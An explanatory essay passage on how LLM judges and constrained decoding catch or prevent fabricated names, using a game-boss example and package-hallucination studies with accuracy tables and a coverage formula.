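Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), experts who checked statements against long medical reviews agreed on 69% of them and spent about six minutes on each. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that model judges with fact-checking tools matched the ground truth on long factual answers more often than human annotators did. The researchers suggest that time limits and fatigue affect people more.

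Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, fixed both the date and the permitted sources for each verdict. They took 1,913 claims from models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Three annotators labelled each claim using pages from government bodies, news organisations, companies and similar sources. Two more people then checked 50 of the claims against the chosen passages, and both agreed with the original label 94% of the time.

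The sources supported 49% of the claims, refuted 13% and left 29% unsettled. The rest weren't checkable factual claims. Only two claims had no permitted page at all, so claims usually went unsettled because the pages found didn't contain the answer. For example, a search for a little-known game could easily return a review and a shop listing, neither of which names its bosses.

Niwa and colleagues also tested six models on these claims, and all six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. The gap between the best and worst models tripled when the models had to choose the right source instead of reading a supplied passage. A boss's name is usually the direct answer to the user's question, so a checker's average score could overstate how well it catches false names.

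These studies suggest that judges agree most when the claim is precise and they all read the same decisive passage. The claim that a game has a boss called Drowned Warden is precise. Given a full list of the game's bosses, people and programs should rarely disagree about it, but that list may be hard to find.

### Restricting the generator to real names

A generator can also use the record while it writes. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of 706,618 names on PyPI. When a model's output reaches an install command, it works out which next tokens could still lead to a listed name. It gives all other tokens a probability of zero by setting their scores to minus infinity, and it lets the name end only when it matches an entry.

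For the game, the list would contain three names. In the earlier example of weak recall, after producing "Drowned", the model gave "Cantor" a probability of 38% and "Warden" 31%. Only "Cantor" can complete a listed name, so its probability becomes 100% and the model can't produce "Drowned Warden", however strongly it associates the words.

Liu and colleagues compared this method with two others on five open models. One of the other methods adds real package names from a search to the prompt, and the second has the model check and revise its own answer. The table shows the share of recommended packages that were false.

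| Model | No safeguard | Real names in the prompt | Self-check | Restricted to the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 8.4% | 5.8% | 7.6% | 0% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 6.3% | 5.9% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 3.3% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.9% | 4.8% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.7% | 5.2% | 4.2% | 0% |

A generator can get the full benefit of a list of real packages without a separate judge, but access to the list isn't enough. Adding some real names to the prompt helped little, because the search may not find the right package and the model can still ignore what it finds. Restricting the model to names on the list prevents fabricated names by design, but it made responses 7% to 28% slower.

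Retraining was less reliable. In another test, fine-tuning DeepSeek-Coder on code without false packages reduced its rate of producing them from 16.1% to 2.7%, but its score on a general coding test fell from 72.6% to 45.7%. The restriction left that score unchanged.

Restricting a model to real names doesn't make its answer correct. Suppose someone asks which boss guards the sunken chapel, and the model starts with "Ashen". The only allowed name that starts that way is "Ashen Warden", a real boss but the wrong one. A lookup would confirm that the boss exists, so the user would have less reason to suspect an error than with an invented name.

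The same applies to packages. The models recommended roughly as many packages with the restriction as without it, so they presumably replaced many false names with listed ones. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how often those packages suited the task. They note that a listed package may be incompatible with the code, and that their program covers only one kind of install command.

A name listed in a registry may even be dangerous. Churilov found at least 23 names in the models' output that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Thirteen of them still existed on npm as harmless placeholders, so simply checking whether the name existed would not have ruled them out.

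### When the record is incomplete or wrong

A fan wiki, unlike a package registry, may be incomplete. It may describe every major boss but leave out a merchant who has two lines of dialogue. If a share r of a model's names are real, and the wiki lists a share c of real characters and no false ones, then:

P(real | not listed) = r(1 − c) / (r(1 − c) + 1 − r)

In the earlier list of 100 names, 70 were real (r = 0.7). If the wiki covers 99% of characters, 2% of the unlisted names are real. At 90% coverage, 19% are real. At 50% coverage, 54% are real, so a judge that rejected every unlisted name would be wrong about most of them.

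Translation can also lead a judge to flag a real name as fabricated. If the game first appeared in Japanese, an unofficial translation might have called Drowned Cantor "Drowned Singer". A search of the official English script wouldn't find that name, although it refers to a real character. A judge needs a table of alternative names, just as the package study needed a table of modules.

Unused material can mislead a judge in the opposite direction. Suppose the studio planned a boss called Drowned Warden, cut it, and left the name in a file. A text search would find the name, but no player could meet the character. A wiki might also describe a boss from a fan-made mod without making clear that it isn't in the original game.

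A nearly correct record can be worse than none. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of 40 reference answers in MT-Bench, a widely used test, were wrong or inconsistent. One gave a triangle's area as 0 instead of 3. When they gave judges deliberately wrong references, the judges rejected correct answers more often, while unrelated references didn't have this effect. Judges sometimes detected the error and overruled the reference, but a judge could hardly do that for a boss it had never learned about.

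An invented name can also enter the record. Players did this on purpose with Glorbo, and a wiki editor could do it by accident after trusting a chatbot. Churilov found that people registered 25 of the 2,282 false package names, or roughly 1%, over about six months. Some of those people may have been researchers or defenders reserving the names.

The 104 names that all five models invented were public by mistake during that time. People registered one of them and 24 of the other 2,178, about 1% of each group. Publication had no visible effect, but the study was too small to detect less than about a tenfold increase.

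A judge can reduce this risk by checking the name against a copy of the record made before the model answered. If "Drowned Warden" first appears on the wiki a week after a chatbot gave the name to a player, the page may only be repeating the chatbot. But an old copy also lacks real additions, which is why some real packages were wrongly flagged as fabricated when checked against static package lists. If the record includes the date of each entry, as the registries do, a judge can use the current version without treating later additions as confirmation.
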